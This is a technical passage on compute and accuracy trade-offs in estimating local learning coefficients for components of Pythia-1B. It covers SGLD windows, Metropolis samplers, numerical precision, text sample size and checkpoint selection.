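In the SGLD sweep of Pythia-1B, the reported estimates average all 160 updates, including the nominal burn-in. Ji and colleagues tested this choice by recomputing the estimates from only the last 60 draws for 20,654 cells with saved losses. At the checkpoints where they could compare all 144 components, the two sets of estimates ranked the components almost identically, with a median correlation of 0.994. But the values differed substantially. Among estimates above 0.1, those from the last 60 draws were a median of 1.89 times the all-update values.

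The loss was also still rising. In 90.5% of the cells, the mean loss was higher over the last 30 draws than over the 30 before them. The median increase was 0.128, which adds about 0.23 to the estimate after multiplication by nβ. These numbers look much like those of a chain that is only spreading. On a quadratic loss, such a chain's excess loss would grow in proportion to the number of steps. The average step number is about 130 for the last 60 updates and about 80 for all 160, so the mean excess loss over the last 60 would be 1.63 times the mean over all 160. The observed ratio of 1.89 suggests that the loss rose somewhat faster, although by then the chains had moved the weights by several times their typical size, too far to expect a quadratic loss.

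The correlation of 0.994 shows that the choice of window hardly affects the ranking. It is weak evidence that the ranking is right, because both averages come from the same chains and share 60 of their 160 updates, and any factor common to all components leaves the order unchanged.

Chains that are still spreading could also give a stable but wrong ranking of components. On a quadratic loss, their estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, whereas the LLC is proportional to the number of curved directions. In the earlier example, the first component has ten directions of curvature 1, which sum to 10, and the second has four of curvature 100, which sum to 400. Under either window, short chains would give the second component an estimate 40 times as high as the first, although its true LLC is lower.

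Some results are similar under both windows. Ji and colleagues compared each component's curve with how well a linear readout of the network's activations could recover the distance to the latest unmatched opening bracket. The median correlation over training was 0.713 with all updates and 0.728 with only the last 60. The changes from one checkpoint to the next barely correlated, at 0.053 and 0.062 respectively. So the short chains followed the slow trend, but they were of little use for identifying the two checkpoints between which the network learned something.

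### Adding an accept-or-reject step

SGLD accepts every move, so a step size that is too large distorts the distribution it samples. Metropolis samplers propose a move and then accept or reject it at random, with probabilities chosen so that the chain eventually samples the intended distribution. Their step size affects how long this takes, but not which distribution the chain reaches.

Ji and colleagues used the simplest version at the final checkpoint. They measured displacements relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix and set the spread r of the Gaussian pull to 0.1, or 10% of that size. In these units, r = 0.1 corresponds to γ = 100. From a displacement u, the sampler proposes

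u′ = √(1 − b²)·u + b·r·ξ, with ξ drawn from N(0, I)

On its own, this proposal would sample exactly from the Gaussian pull's distribution. The data enter through the acceptance probability, which is 1 if the loss falls and exp(−nβ × increase in loss) if it rises. With b = 0.9, each proposal keeps only about 44% of the old displacement and adds random noise.

This test needs no gradient, so it skips the backward pass. But it requires the loss on all 128 strings, because the acceptance rule depends on small differences in loss that the noise of a small batch would corrupt. Four chains of 768 transitions process about 50 million tokens, compared with 327,680 for an SGLD cell. Counting only forward passes, running this sampler on all 22,176 cells of Pythia-1B would take about 1.2 times the model's training compute, or roughly 0.7 times with stored activations.

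Ji and colleagues instead measured all 144 components at one checkpoint, on synthetic brackets and on brackets in natural text, for a total of 288 targets. Targets that failed the diagnostics after 512 draws could have a longer run of 1,024, and all 288 passed. When they repeated the whole experiment with displacements measured in the original weights, 287 targets passed with 512 draws and one needed the longer run.

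As a check, they changed b from 0.9 to 0.5 for 18 components on both kinds of text. All 36 estimates stayed within three of their deliberately cautious standard errors, as expected if b affects only the sampler's efficiency. There is no comparable guarantee for changing ε in SGLD.

Sampling succeeded at all 288 targets largely because the inverse temperature of 1,000 is moderate. At this value the data barely reshape the Gaussian, so sampling is easy with proposals that are nearly fresh Gaussian draws. For the same reason, the estimate is close to a plain sum of curvatures. Its ranking on the synthetic task correlates at 0.997 with a direct measurement of that sum. Doubling r roughly quadruples the estimate, and doubling nβ roughly doubles it, whereas a count of directions would have levelled off.

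Getting closer to a count requires raising nβ, which made sampling difficult. Ji and colleagues sampled seven components at six checkpoints, using three values of r from 0.05 to 0.4 and five values of nβ from 100 to a million. For each combination, they sampled both the actual loss and its quadratic approximation, giving 630 pairs of targets. The proposals now followed exact gradients, and each chain ran for 1,024 warm-up iterations and 1,024 draws. Both targets passed the diagnostics for the loss in only 405 pairs, and for every recorded quantity in only 329.

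Many failures came at nβ of 100,000 or more, and the trade-off between steep and flat directions explains them. Suppose r = 0.15, which makes γ about 44, and the steepest direction has a curvature μ of 0.01. At nβ = 1,000, the combined strength nβμ + γ is 54 in that direction and 44 in a flat one, so a single step size suits both. At nβ = 1,000,000, the values are about 10,000 and 44. With a step small enough for the steep direction, the sampler then takes over two hundred times as long to explore the flat direction as the steep one.

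The other failures were mostly in MLPs at r = 0.4. There the chains left the region where the model's predictions stay nearly unchanged, and the loss was no longer approximately quadratic. Longer chains might pass the R-hat check, but the estimate would describe a wider neighbourhood than intended.

At nβ up to 10,000 and r up to 0.15, the chains generally passed, but the estimates still grew in proportion to nβ. At higher nβ, where growth should slow as the estimate turns into a count, the chains did not mix well enough to confirm the slowdown. If the full set was again 128 strings of 128 tokens, each target used about 134 million tokens with gradients. One such estimate for every cell would take around ten times the training compute of Pythia-1B, or about four times with the savings from freezing, and the chains would still often fail at the higher nβ values that matter most for estimating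 the LLC itself.

### A benchmark with known answers

Convergence diagnostics cannot show whether settled chains give the right LLC. To check this, Hitchcock and Hoogland used deep linear networks, as Lau and colleagues had. Many sets of matrices in such a network have the same product, so the best settings form a complicated surface along which the LLC varies. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the smallest LLC on that surface, which is only a lower bound for a randomly chosen setting. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead constructed settings whose exact LLC they could calculate.

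The networks started as matrices of zeros and ones, for which the LLC follows from the ranks of the layers' products. Random, invertible changes of basis then gave the weights more realistic values without changing the LLC. The networks came in four size classes, from about 100,000 to about 100 million weights, with up to 40 layers in the largest.

All the settings in these networks were the most degenerate kind, where the LLC is at its minimum. The researchers also tested less degenerate settings, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights. Calculating the true LLC for these settings means solving a sequence of integer optimization problems that soon becomes unmanageably long.

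One study compared plain SGLD with four variants. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD adapt each weight's updates to its recent gradients, as the training algorithms RMSProp and Adam do. SGHMC adds momentum, and SGNHT adds a thermostat that corrects for gradient noise. The study ran a single chain for each network and step size, to leave compute for testing more networks. It recorded the relative error, its variability, how often the chain failed numerically, and how often two estimates were in the correct order.

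Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but with plain SGLD, many chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less and ordered more pairs correctly. Correct ordering matters most for studies that compare heads or follow them through training.

RMSProp-SGLD keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, divides that weight's step size by roughly the square root of this average, and scales the noise to match. Weights with steep gradients take smaller steps and the others take larger ones, which eases the conflict between steep and flat directions. This helps only to the extent that steepness follows individual weights, because the method can't give a separate step size to a steep direction that mixes thousands of weights equally. It stores one extra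 number for each weight it moves, or about 8 megabytes for a head in Pythia-1B.

Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer it to AdamSGLD mainly because its failures are easier to see. When the step size is too large, its loss trace shows large spikes and its estimates rise orders of magnitude above d/2, the highest possible value for a model with d weights. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in the trace. Visible failures make a sampler easier to tune on a language model, whose true LLC is unknown.

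RMSProp-SGLD was also tested on individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer without MLPs, where it gave consistent curves over training and plain SGLD did not. Its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD returned invalid numbers, whereas SGLD could return plausible ones. These results are encouraging for component sweeps, but they show only that the estimates are stable, because there were no true values to check their accuracy against.

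On the linear networks, plain SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate settings but was accurate at the less degenerate ones, where RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD overestimated it. If a component's degeneracy changes during training, part of an apparent change in its LLC could come from sampler error. Linear networks are a limited test of this effect because their LLC is always half the number of directions that lead away from the surface of best settings, while in other networks it can be lower.

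### The cost of tuning

Plain SGLD has three main settings: ε, γ and nβ. Trying every combination of five values for each takes 125 runs. If every run uses the full budget for a cell, tuning on one cell of Pythia-1B takes 0.6% as much compute as the sweep, and tuning on ten representative cells takes 5.6%. Tuning each of the 144 components at one checkpoint takes 18,000 runs, or 81% of a sweep. Tuning every cell separately would multiply the compute by 125, so the number of cells that can share settings matters most.

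On a quadratic loss, a tuning grid of 25 runs can replace one of 125, because the estimate depends on the settings only through the ratio nβ/γ and the product εγ. For example, multiplying nβ and γ by ten and dividing ε by ten leaves the estimate unchanged at every step. This does not hold beyond the quadratic region, because the rescaling also makes the sampler's displacements smaller.

Ji and colleagues used very little compute to tune their SGLD sweep. They calibrated the settings on heads at training step 2,000, used them for all heads at all checkpoints, and scaled them by hand for MLPs, layers and the whole network. For their first Metropolis experiment, they ran short pilots on one head and one MLP with 32 strings. The gradient-based Metropolis chains adapted their settings automatically during warm-up, which was half of each run.

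One step size probably does not suit every cell. For the median component in Pythia-1B, the sum of curvatures fell by a factor of 9.4 during training before rising again. For the MLP in layer 0, it was about 90 times as large at initialization as at step 32,000. The largest safe step size depends on the largest curvature, not the sum, but it probably varies a lot too. In another test by Ji and colleagues, chains with γ = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁴ diverged for MLPs and for the whole network but not for heads.

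Each cell can have its own ε if the chains settle and the steps are small enough, because ε then has little effect on the estimate. In short chains, ε affects the estimate directly. The Pythia sweep used ε = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for heads and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for MLPs, both with 160 updates, so the MLPs' weights spread out with only 60% of the variance of the heads' weights. On a quadratic loss, an MLP's estimate would have been about 40% lower than that of a head with the same curvatures. Comparisons among heads or among MLPs avoid this problem.

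The other two settings, γ and nβ, help define the quantity being estimated, so changing them from cell to cell would make the values hard to compare. Even a common γ requires a choice of units. In their Metropolis experiments, Ji and colleagues ranked the components once with displacements relative to the typical weight in each matrix and once with the same absolute displacement for all weights. The two rankings correlated at only 0.72 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural text. All chains had passed the diagnostics, so running them longer would not have removed the disagreement. The two versions also differed in the overall size of the displacements, which may account for some of the disagreement.

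A sweep can save many steps by extending only the chains that fail, rather than running every cell for the same number of steps. Ji and colleagues did this in a set of 288 Metropolis runs on 18 components with varied settings. Of these, 246 passed with 512 draws per chain, 37 needed 1,024, and three needed 2,048. The last two, both for the MLP in layer 15 with r doubled, passed with 4,096 draws and a retuned proposal. If each chain has a single burn-in of 256 transitions and each extension continues the existing chain, the average is about 875 transitions per chain. Running every chain for 4,096 draws would have taken about five times as many.

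## Sampling in reduced precision

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory a network needs and usually speeds up its matrix multiplications. Rounding can make a restricted sampler less accurate in three places: the forward and backward passes through the frozen network, the stored weights of the sampled component, and the subtraction of the loss at w* from the loss at the sampled weights. Lower precision can save time in the passes through the frozen network because they use nearly all the compute. The stored weights and the subtraction take very little compute, but careless rounding in either can ruin the estimate.

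### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that gives its power of two, and a fraction. The usual 32-bit format, float32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. *Mixed precision training*, a page of the fast.ai software documentation, explains that the 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps the same exponent but has only 7 fraction bits. It therefore covers the same range as float32 with much less precision. The older float16 format has a narrower range, so training programs multiply the loss by a large factor to stop small gradients from rounding to zero. They can skip this step with bfloat16.

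Bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The gap between them is 2⁻¹³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, near 0.03 and 0.0625 near 10. The corresponding float32 gaps are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶.

### Rounding the sampled weights

A typical weight in Pythia-1B has a magnitude of about 0.024, where the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The SGLD sweep uses a step size of ε = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for heads, so the noise has a standard deviation of 5 × 10⁻³ per step, or about 41 gaps. In test runs with these settings, Ji and colleagues found that the median size of the gradient term was about 10⁻⁵ of the noise. That is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per weight, or 1/2,500 of a gap.

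Without noise, such a gradient would never change a bfloat16 weight, because adding 5 × 10⁻⁸ and rounding to the nearest value would return the old weight at every step.

The noise prevents this by moving the weight to an essentially random point between two representable values before rounding. The gradient shifts that point by 1/2,500 of a gap, so about once in 2,500 steps it changes which value is nearest, and the weight lands one whole gap further. On average, the weight moves by exactly the gradient term. Rounding also adds variance, but only about 0.005% of the noise's variance.

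For this to work, the program must add the gradient term and the noise together before rounding. If it updates the stored weight with the gradient first and the noise second, rounding erases the gradient update and the chain becomes a random walk. In a control run by Ji and colleagues, removing the loss gradient from a chain on the whole network at the final checkpoint raised the mean loss from 10.56 to 11.59 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), compared with 1.38 at the trained weights. Losing the gradient to rounding in that chain would therefore make the LLC estimate about 11% too high, and the mistake would not be obvious from the loss trace.

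Smaller steps are harder to represent because the noise shrinks as √ε. The same tests included strongly localized chains with ε = 10⁻⁷, for which the noise is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, or 2.6 gaps. At ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the noise is a twelfth of a gap, so rounding to the nearest value returns the old weight almost every time. The chain stays at w*, and the estimate is close to zero.

Stochastic rounding avoids the freeze by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average, so small gradient updates are not systematically lost. But a weight that should move by a twelfth of a gap moves by a whole gap or not at all. For noise of standard deviation σ much smaller than the gap Δ, the variance per step is about 0.8Δσ instead of σ², which in this example is about ten times too large. On a quadratic loss, the mean excess loss is proportional to the variance of the weights, so the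 LLC estimate would also be about ten times too high.

Zhang, Wilson and De Sa (2022), in *Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, analysed this problem for samplers in general. They compared two ways of applying a rounding function Q:

low-precision weights: w ← Q( w + gradient term + noise )

full-precision copy: w ← w + gradient term computed at Q(w) + noise

Their bound on the sampling error for low-precision weights contains Δ² divided by the step size, so the bound grows as the steps shrink. They confirmed the effect by sampling a standard Gaussian with 8-bit numbers spaced 1/8 apart. The samples had the right mean but too large a variance, and smaller steps increased the variance further. With a full-precision copy, the sampler converged at every step size they tried. A later paper, *Enhancing Low-Precision Sampling via Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023),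 also warns about small steps with low-precision weights.

Zhang and colleagues also devised a rounding rule for cases where a full-precision copy takes too much memory. It draws each new weight from the neighbouring representable values, with probabilities chosen to give the right mean and variance. In the Gaussian test, it was as accurate as the full-precision copy.

The two methods differed more on real networks. For an image classifier on CIFAR-100, the error rate was 22.58% with 32-bit sampling and 22.59% with 8-bit arithmetic and a full-precision copy of the weights. Storing the weights in low precision raised it to 26.38%, or to 25.22% with the corrected rounding. On the larger ImageNet, the researchers could not get reasonable results with low-precision stored weights.

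These experiments are only indirect evidence for LLC estimation. They measured the accuracy of predictions averaged over many sampled networks, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such averaging can compensate for coarse individual samples. An LLC estimate averages the losses of the samples instead, so excess variance in the samples directly affects the estimate.

For a restricted sampler, the full-precision copy is the obvious choice, because a single component's weights take little memory. The component's own multiplications can also run in float32 with little extra compute, since a head holds only about 0.2% of the network's weights. Using rounded weights for these multiplications would still introduce only a modest error. Rounding would add less than 0.1% to the mean square of a displacement of 5% of a typical weight, even though that displacement spans only about ten bfloat16 gaps.

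### Subtracting two nearly equal losses

Rounding does more damage in the loss, because the estimator depends on a small difference. Suppose a sampler displaces each weight of a head by about 2.5% of the typical weight in its matrix. This is well within the locality region, the set of perturbations that leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. In these units, half the sum of a typical head's curvatures is about 0.05 at the final checkpoint, according to Ji and colleagues. The average KL divergence from the original predictions is therefore

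0.025² × 0.05 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵ nats

A language model computes its probabilities from logits, one score for each word in the vocabulary. For small changes in the logits, the divergence is about half the variance of those changes, so a divergence of 3 × 10⁻⁵ nats corresponds to typical changes of about 0.008. For logits near 10, this is an eighth of the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values. Most logits would round to the same value as before, while about one in ten would change by a full gap.

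The rounding errors do not cancel, because the divergence depends on the squares of the changes in the logits. If the logits' positions between representable values are random, the computed divergence is about six times too high. Averaging over more text would not remove this bias, because rounding raises the expected divergence at every position. The estimator multiplies the divergence by nβ, so at nβ = 1,000 this head's estimate would be about 0.2 instead of 0.03.

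Computing only the logits in float32 would not solve the problem, because the small change must first pass through all the frozen layers above the head, which also round their activations. How much error accumulates depends on the network and would have to be measured.

An error that stays the same throughout a chain is easier to handle. Rounding the frozen weights to bfloat16 once, at load time, causes an error of this kind. If the components for which Ji and colleagues list curvatures are typical, rounding every head and MLP in the final checkpoint changes its predictions by roughly 3 × 10⁻⁵ nats, about as much as the perturbation above. This matters little if the loss at w* also comes from the rounded network. If that loss comes from a float32 network, part of the rounding error enters every estimate. The error would also tend to look like a real result, since Urdshals, Lau and colleagues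 (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, found that Pythia models with larger LLCs tend to tolerate less compression, including lower-precision weights.

The sum over positions is also sensitive to precision. At the final checkpoint, the average loss for a closing bracket is about 1.38 nats, so the sum over 5,475 positions should be about 7,550. A running total in bfloat16 would stop at 512, because adjacent bfloat16 values there are 4 apart and adding 1.38 no longer changes the rounded total. Numerical libraries usually keep such totals in float32, but rounding the final average to bfloat16 would still hide differences smaller than about 0.004.

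The precision needed in the loss depends on nβ and on the size of the perturbation. An error of 10⁻⁶ nats changes the estimate by 0.001 at nβ = 1,000 and by 1 at nβ = 1,000,000. The SGLD sweep of Pythia-1B used nβ = 1.77, and its chains often moved far enough to raise the loss by a nat or more, so small rounding errors in the loss would hardly have affected its estimates.

### Precision in published work

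Ji and colleagues nevertheless ran the SGLD sweep in float32. The chains' saved initial losses matched a separate evaluation to within 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ nats, a negligible difference at that inverse temperature.

Their Metropolis samplers also ran the network in float32. For the version without gradients, the researchers disabled TF32, a faster mode on NVIDIA GPUs that rounds the inputs to each matrix multiplication to fewer bits, and computed log probabilities and divergences in float64. The version with gradients used float64 for the loss sums. The extra precision helps because a KL divergence is a sum of positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. In the example above, terms proportional to logit changes of 0.008 leave a total of only 3 × 10⁻⁵, which a slight error in normalizing either distribution can distort. Using float64 only at this last stage adds little computation.

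The researchers checked the stored activations in the gradient-free Metropolis program by comparing its log probabilities with those from a complete forward pass, at the trained weights and at the first perturbed state, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. They also rebuilt some of the sampled networks from their random seeds and reproduced the original divergences to within 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ nats. They then inserted the perturbed component's output into the unperturbed network, which should give the same predictions as perturbing the component itself. The predictions were identical for an MLP, but for a head the log probabilities differed by up to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The two calculations added the heads' outputs in different orders, which can visibly change results even in float32.

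To measure local curvature, Ji and colleagues loaded float32 weights and did all further arithmetic in float64. The smallest displacements were about 0.16% of a typical weight, which changes a head's predictions by only about 10⁻⁷ nats. To cancel the quadratic part, they also subtracted four times the loss at half the displacement. For a typical head displaced by 2.5%, the remainder is about 10⁻⁸ nats, which errors in float32 log probabilities could easily exceed. In the run covering all 22,176 cells, every cell had to reproduce the original network's output to within 10⁻⁷.

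Researchers often use the DevInterp software library for LLC estimation. The documentation for its first version, *devinterp.optim package* by the research organization Timaeus, lists no SGLD optimizer setting that controls precision. A PyTorch optimizer normally updates weights in the format they were loaded in, so a user who loads the whole model in bfloat16 to save memory may also sample in bfloat16. The second version, described in Timaeus' *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*, lets users supply their own loss function, so they can at least compute the loss from the model's logits in higher precision.

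No direct test of restricted LLCs in bfloat16 appears to have been published. Repeating the SGLD sweep in bfloat16 at six checkpoints, with the same seeds and batches, would take about 4% of the compute for all 154. The test would also have to include smaller displacements, because agreement between chains that move far from w* would be little evidence that bfloat16 preserves small differences in loss. The deep linear networks of Hitchcock and Hoogland would allow a comparison with exact LLCs, but they lack the vocabulary-sized output where much of the rounding problem arises.

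### A mixed scheme

The evidence supports a mixed-precision scheme, though this is an untested inference. The program would keep the sampled weights, the noise and the pull towards w* in float32, and use bfloat16 for the frozen network when it computes gradients. It would compute the losses for the estimate, including the loss at w*, in separate float32 forward passes, with log probabilities and sums in float64. It could store the frozen weights in a 16-bit format and convert each layer to float32 when a pass reaches it.

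Theory offers some support for using less precise gradients. In Zhang and colleagues' bound for a full-precision copy, the error from rounding the gradient shrinks with the step size. Their proof requires a strongly convex function, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The Gaussian pull ensures this for a quadratic loss with no downward curvature. The proof also assumes stochastic rounding, but GPUs normally round to the nearest value, so small systematic errors in the gradient could remain.

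Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32h*, found that automatic mixed precision, which runs suitable operations in 16 bits, made training a language model 1.58 times as fast as in float32, raising throughput from 12,599 to 19,921 tokens per second. A faster setting for float32 matrix multiplication gave 15,402 tokens per second, and combining it with mixed precision gave 19,997, hardly more than mixed precision alone. The speedup from mixed precision may be smaller for a sampler with small batches, or larger on other GPUs. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 8-bit training was about four times as fast as 32-bit, but they only simulated low precision themselves, so they did not measure a speedup.

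Calculating the loss separately in float32 would offset some or all of the gain from bfloat16. With the other weights frozen, the forward and backward passes take about the same compute. If bfloat16 makes both 1.58 times as fast, but the forward pass is repeated in float32 at every step, sampling takes about 13% longer than it would in float32 throughout. If the loss is recorded only at every tenth step, sampling is about 1.46 times as fast as in float32. Successive draws are similar, so a long chain loses little information when most losses are skipped. However, the Pythia-1B sweep used only 60 draws per chain, which would leave six losses, probably too few.

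The earlier estimate of 117 GPU-hours for sweeping Pythia-1B already assumed 16-bit training speed. Thomas's ratio implies that the sweep would take about 185 hours in float32 and about 126 with the mixed scheme. For Pythia-12B, the same calculation gives 28,400 hours in float32 and 19,400 with the mixed scheme, and longer chains would need proportionately more.

This scheme would give almost no speedup for gradient-free Metropolis samplers, because every acceptance test needs an accurate loss. SGLD chains that raise the loss by a nat or more could probably skip the separate float32 pass and keep the full speedup of about 1.6 times.

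## Using fewer tokens, checkpoints and components

Lower precision speeds up a sweep by a factor of less than two. Leaving out tokens, checkpoints or components can save far more, because the compute a sweep needs is proportional to the number of each. How much information this loses depends on what one leaves out.

### Text for the gradient and text for the loss

Each step of an SGLD chain uses text to compute the gradient that moves the weights, and the estimator uses text to compute the loss at the weights the chain visits. Lau and colleagues' shortcut uses one small batch for both calculations, but they require very different amounts of text.

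The gradient can be rough, because the sampler adds noise to it anyway. Suppose the gradient for one weight varies between strings with variance v. With m strings per batch, this variation adds ε²(nβ)²v/(4m) to the variance of each update, while the deliberate noise has variance ε. The ratio of the two is

ε(nβ)²v / (4m)

At a fixed step size, raising nβ tenfold therefore requires a hundred times as many strings per batch to keep the ratio the same. In the SGLD sweep of Pythia-1B, the whole gradient term was only about 10⁻⁵ of the noise, so batches of 8 strings were more than enough for moving the chain, and one string would probably have been enough.

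Measuring the loss usually takes more text, and a program can measure it on different inputs from those that move the chains. The blog post *Interpreting Complexity* describes chains that move on random batches while the program records how the loss changes on each input in a fixed set. It tests this on a small image classifier trained with 10% of its labels deliberately wrong. The loss rose more on the mislabelled images than on the others, and recording it for 3,000 images over 1,000 steps took about 30 seconds on a laptop.

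Scoring strings during the chain takes more compute for a language model. With the other weights frozen, an SGLD step takes about 4N operations per token and a forward pass takes 2N. Scoring 128 strings therefore takes as much compute as eight steps with 8 strings each, so scoring them at every tenth step would add 80% to the chain's compute.

One chain could also provide results for code, prose and mathematics if the scored text came from a different source than the batches. These results would not be restricted LLCs for each kind of text, because in the definition that Wang and colleagues use, the chosen text determines both the average loss and which weights the chain visits. A chain that runs on general text avoids weights that would raise the loss on prose but not on code.

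### The error from a limited sample

Suppose the estimator scores T tokens. For each token, take its average loss over the draws and subtract its loss at w*. The estimate is nβ times the mean of these differences. If they are independent and have standard deviation s, their mean has a standard error of s/√T, so

standard error of the estimate = nβ · s / √T

Halving the error takes four times as many tokens. But tokens from the same string are correlated, so the true error is usually larger than the formula gives. It is safer to average the differences within each string first, then use the number of strings and the spread between their averages in the formula.

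Only distinct scored tokens count towards T, because reusing the same strings reduces only the sampler's noise. T was therefore 5,475 rather than 327,680 for each cell of the Pythia-1B sweep.

The formula also assumes that the perturbed and original weights are scored on the same tokens. Some tokens are much harder to predict than others, so losses might vary by 2 nats from token to token, but most of this variation cancels when the text is the same. If a and b are a token's losses under the two sets of weights, the variance of a − b is Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a,b), and for small perturbations the covariance is almost as large as either variance.

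The weights of the head from the section on precision move by 2.5% of their typical size. The average KL divergence is 3 × 10⁻⁵ nats, which gives an estimate of 0.03 at nβ = 1,000. The table shows the error for a single draw scored at 5,475 positions. The spreads in the first and last rows are assumptions, and the middle row's follows from the size of the changes in the logits.

| Measurement | Spread per position | Standard error of the estimate |
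|---|---|---|
| Loss on observed tokens, different text for the two sets of weights | 2 nats | 38 |
| Loss on observed tokens, same text | 0.008 nats | 0.1 |
| KL divergence, same text | 0.00006 nats | 0.0008 |

Using the same text reduces the error several hundredfold, but the remaining error is still three times the estimate. A small perturbation raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, and these changes do not fully cancel when averaged over a finite text. They cancel exactly in the KL divergence, which averages over every possible next token at each position. With observed tokens, averaging over many draws also reduces the error, because the perturbations point in different directions, but even 100 independent draws would leave an error of about 0.01, a third of the estimate.

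Estimating the rise in loss takes much less text when the perturbation is large. If the loss rises by 1 nat on average, with a spread of 2 nats across positions, 5,475 positions give an error of about 3%. The loss increases in the short SGLD chains on Pythia-1B were in this range, so the small number of strings was not the chains' main weakness.

Batches can also disrupt the pairing. The 128 strings in that sweep form 16 batches. The last 60 updates use every batch three times and 12 of them a fourth time. An average over those updates therefore gives the other four batches too little weight, whereas the loss at w* weights all strings equally. Keeping 64 draws would have avoided this.

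### New strings and new kinds of text

Ji and colleagues tested whether 128 strings are enough by repeating some of their curvature measurements with 128 new bracket strings (5,553 scored positions) and new random perturbations. They measured 33 components at nearly all checkpoints. For each component, they compared how the Fisher trace, the sum of the component's curvatures, changed over training in the new and original measurements. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, was 0.997.

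This is a fairly easy test, because a typical component's trace changes about ninefold during training, so small errors hardly affect the order of its values. A harder test is whether changes in the trace from one checkpoint to the next correlate with changes in the effect of ablating the component. This correlation was 0.55 for both sets of strings, so 128 strings seem to be enough for measuring curvature on this task. The repetition did not include SGLD chains.

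The results changed much more when the type of text changed. In the gradient-free Metropolis runs, the component rankings for synthetic brackets and for brackets in natural text had a correlation of 0.61. Some of this difference is real, since the rankings by ablation effect also differed, with a correlation of 0.67. For example, replacing the outputs of the eight layer-0 heads with their averages at each position removed 3.9% of the model's preference for the correct bracket on synthetic strings and 12.8% on natural text. This means the model relies more on how these heads respond to the particular input when it processes natural text.

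The estimates' rank correlation with ablation effects also fell, from 0.64 on synthetic brackets to 0.16 on natural text, and from 0.51 to −0.18 among the heads alone. The natural sample had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic sample, so its sampling error should be about 5.6 times as large. If the standard deviation of the divergence across positions is twice its mean, the error of an estimate on natural text is about 15%. Much of that error is common to all components, so it probably can't explain the drop in correlation. However, ablation effects may depend on a few unusual positions, so a larger sample would be useful. Matching the size of the synthetic sample would take about 4,000 natural strings at the same density of brackets, or 31 times the compute.

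The drop also depends on how one measures displacement. With the same absolute displacement for all weights, the correlation with ablation was 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural text.

The short SGLD chains gave much more similar rankings for the two kinds of text than ablation did, with a median correlation of 0.89 over 12 checkpoints. Ablation effects at the same checkpoints correlated at only 0.35. This stability isn't necessarily a strength, because the chains moved the weights so far that their estimates may reflect how the network breaks down more than what each component does with the text.

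Theory does give one case in which the choice of text leaves the LLC unchanged. Suppose two datasets contain the same contexts, but each context is between b and B times as common in the second as in the first. The KL divergence is never negative, so the two average divergences satisfy

b·K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ B·K₁

Multiplying the loss by a constant does not change the exponent with which the low-loss volume shrinks, so both datasets have the same LLC. Estimates at a finite nβ can still differ, because they depend on how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The argument fails if one dataset lacks some contexts, since weights that matter only in those contexts can then change without affecting the loss.

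A small random sample and a narrow dataset cause different errors. More strings from the bracket generator would reduce the random error but would not bring the estimates closer to those for natural text. For estimating restricted LLCs on general text, a smaller sample of general text is better than a larger set of strings that are easy to generate.

### Thinning the checkpoints

Of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, 12 come from the first 1,000 steps. The other 142 are 1,000 steps apart, and running them takes up 92% of the compute in a full sweep. Many studies use far fewer checkpoints. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, spaced roughly evenly in the logarithm of the step. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses 20, mostly at successive doublings. Either choice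 would reduce the compute for a sweep to about an eighth.

Logarithmic spacing suits the rapid changes of early training but leaves large gaps later. If the step number doubles from one checkpoint to the next, no checkpoint falls between steps 64,000 and 128,000, which is 45% of the run. In Pythia-1B, such a schedule would show the late rise in the Fisher trace but give only a rough idea of when it happened. Keeping every sixth checkpoint would instead leave too few early in training, with only two of the first twelve retained.

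With other models, researchers may have to use fewer checkpoints because few are public. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) needed checkpoints around step 1,000 and used Pythia as its main model family partly for that reason. Olmo 3 has no public checkpoint from its first training stage between steps 0 and 1,000, and SmolLM3's public checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart.

For two of their more compute-intensive measurements, Ji and colleagues used 28 checkpoints, most of them about 6,000 steps apart. On such a subset, the SGLD sweep of all components would take 0.44% of training compute instead of 2.4%, or about 21 GPU-hours instead of 117. Changes in the Fisher trace of the 33 components correlated with changes in ablation effect at 0.44 on the 28 checkpoints, compared with 0.55 on the full series. With only 27 changes per component, an individual correlation is uncertain by almost 0.2, so the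 drop may not mean much. However, the correlation was still 0.39 when the researchers replaced each component's ablation curve with the median curve of all components, so most of the correlation on the subset came from a trend common to the whole model.

Using fewer checkpoints affects estimates of how fast a coefficient is changing more readily than estimates of its value. If a curve is smooth and its second derivative is at most M in magnitude, drawing a straight line across a gap of length h gives an error of at most Mh²/8 in the value and up to Mh/2 in the slope. As the gap gets smaller, the error in the value therefore shrinks faster than the error in the slope. Widely spaced checkpoints can also miss a brief change entirely. If a coefficient rises at step 10,000 and returns to its old value by step 14,000, checkpoints at steps 9,000 and 15,000 will not show it.

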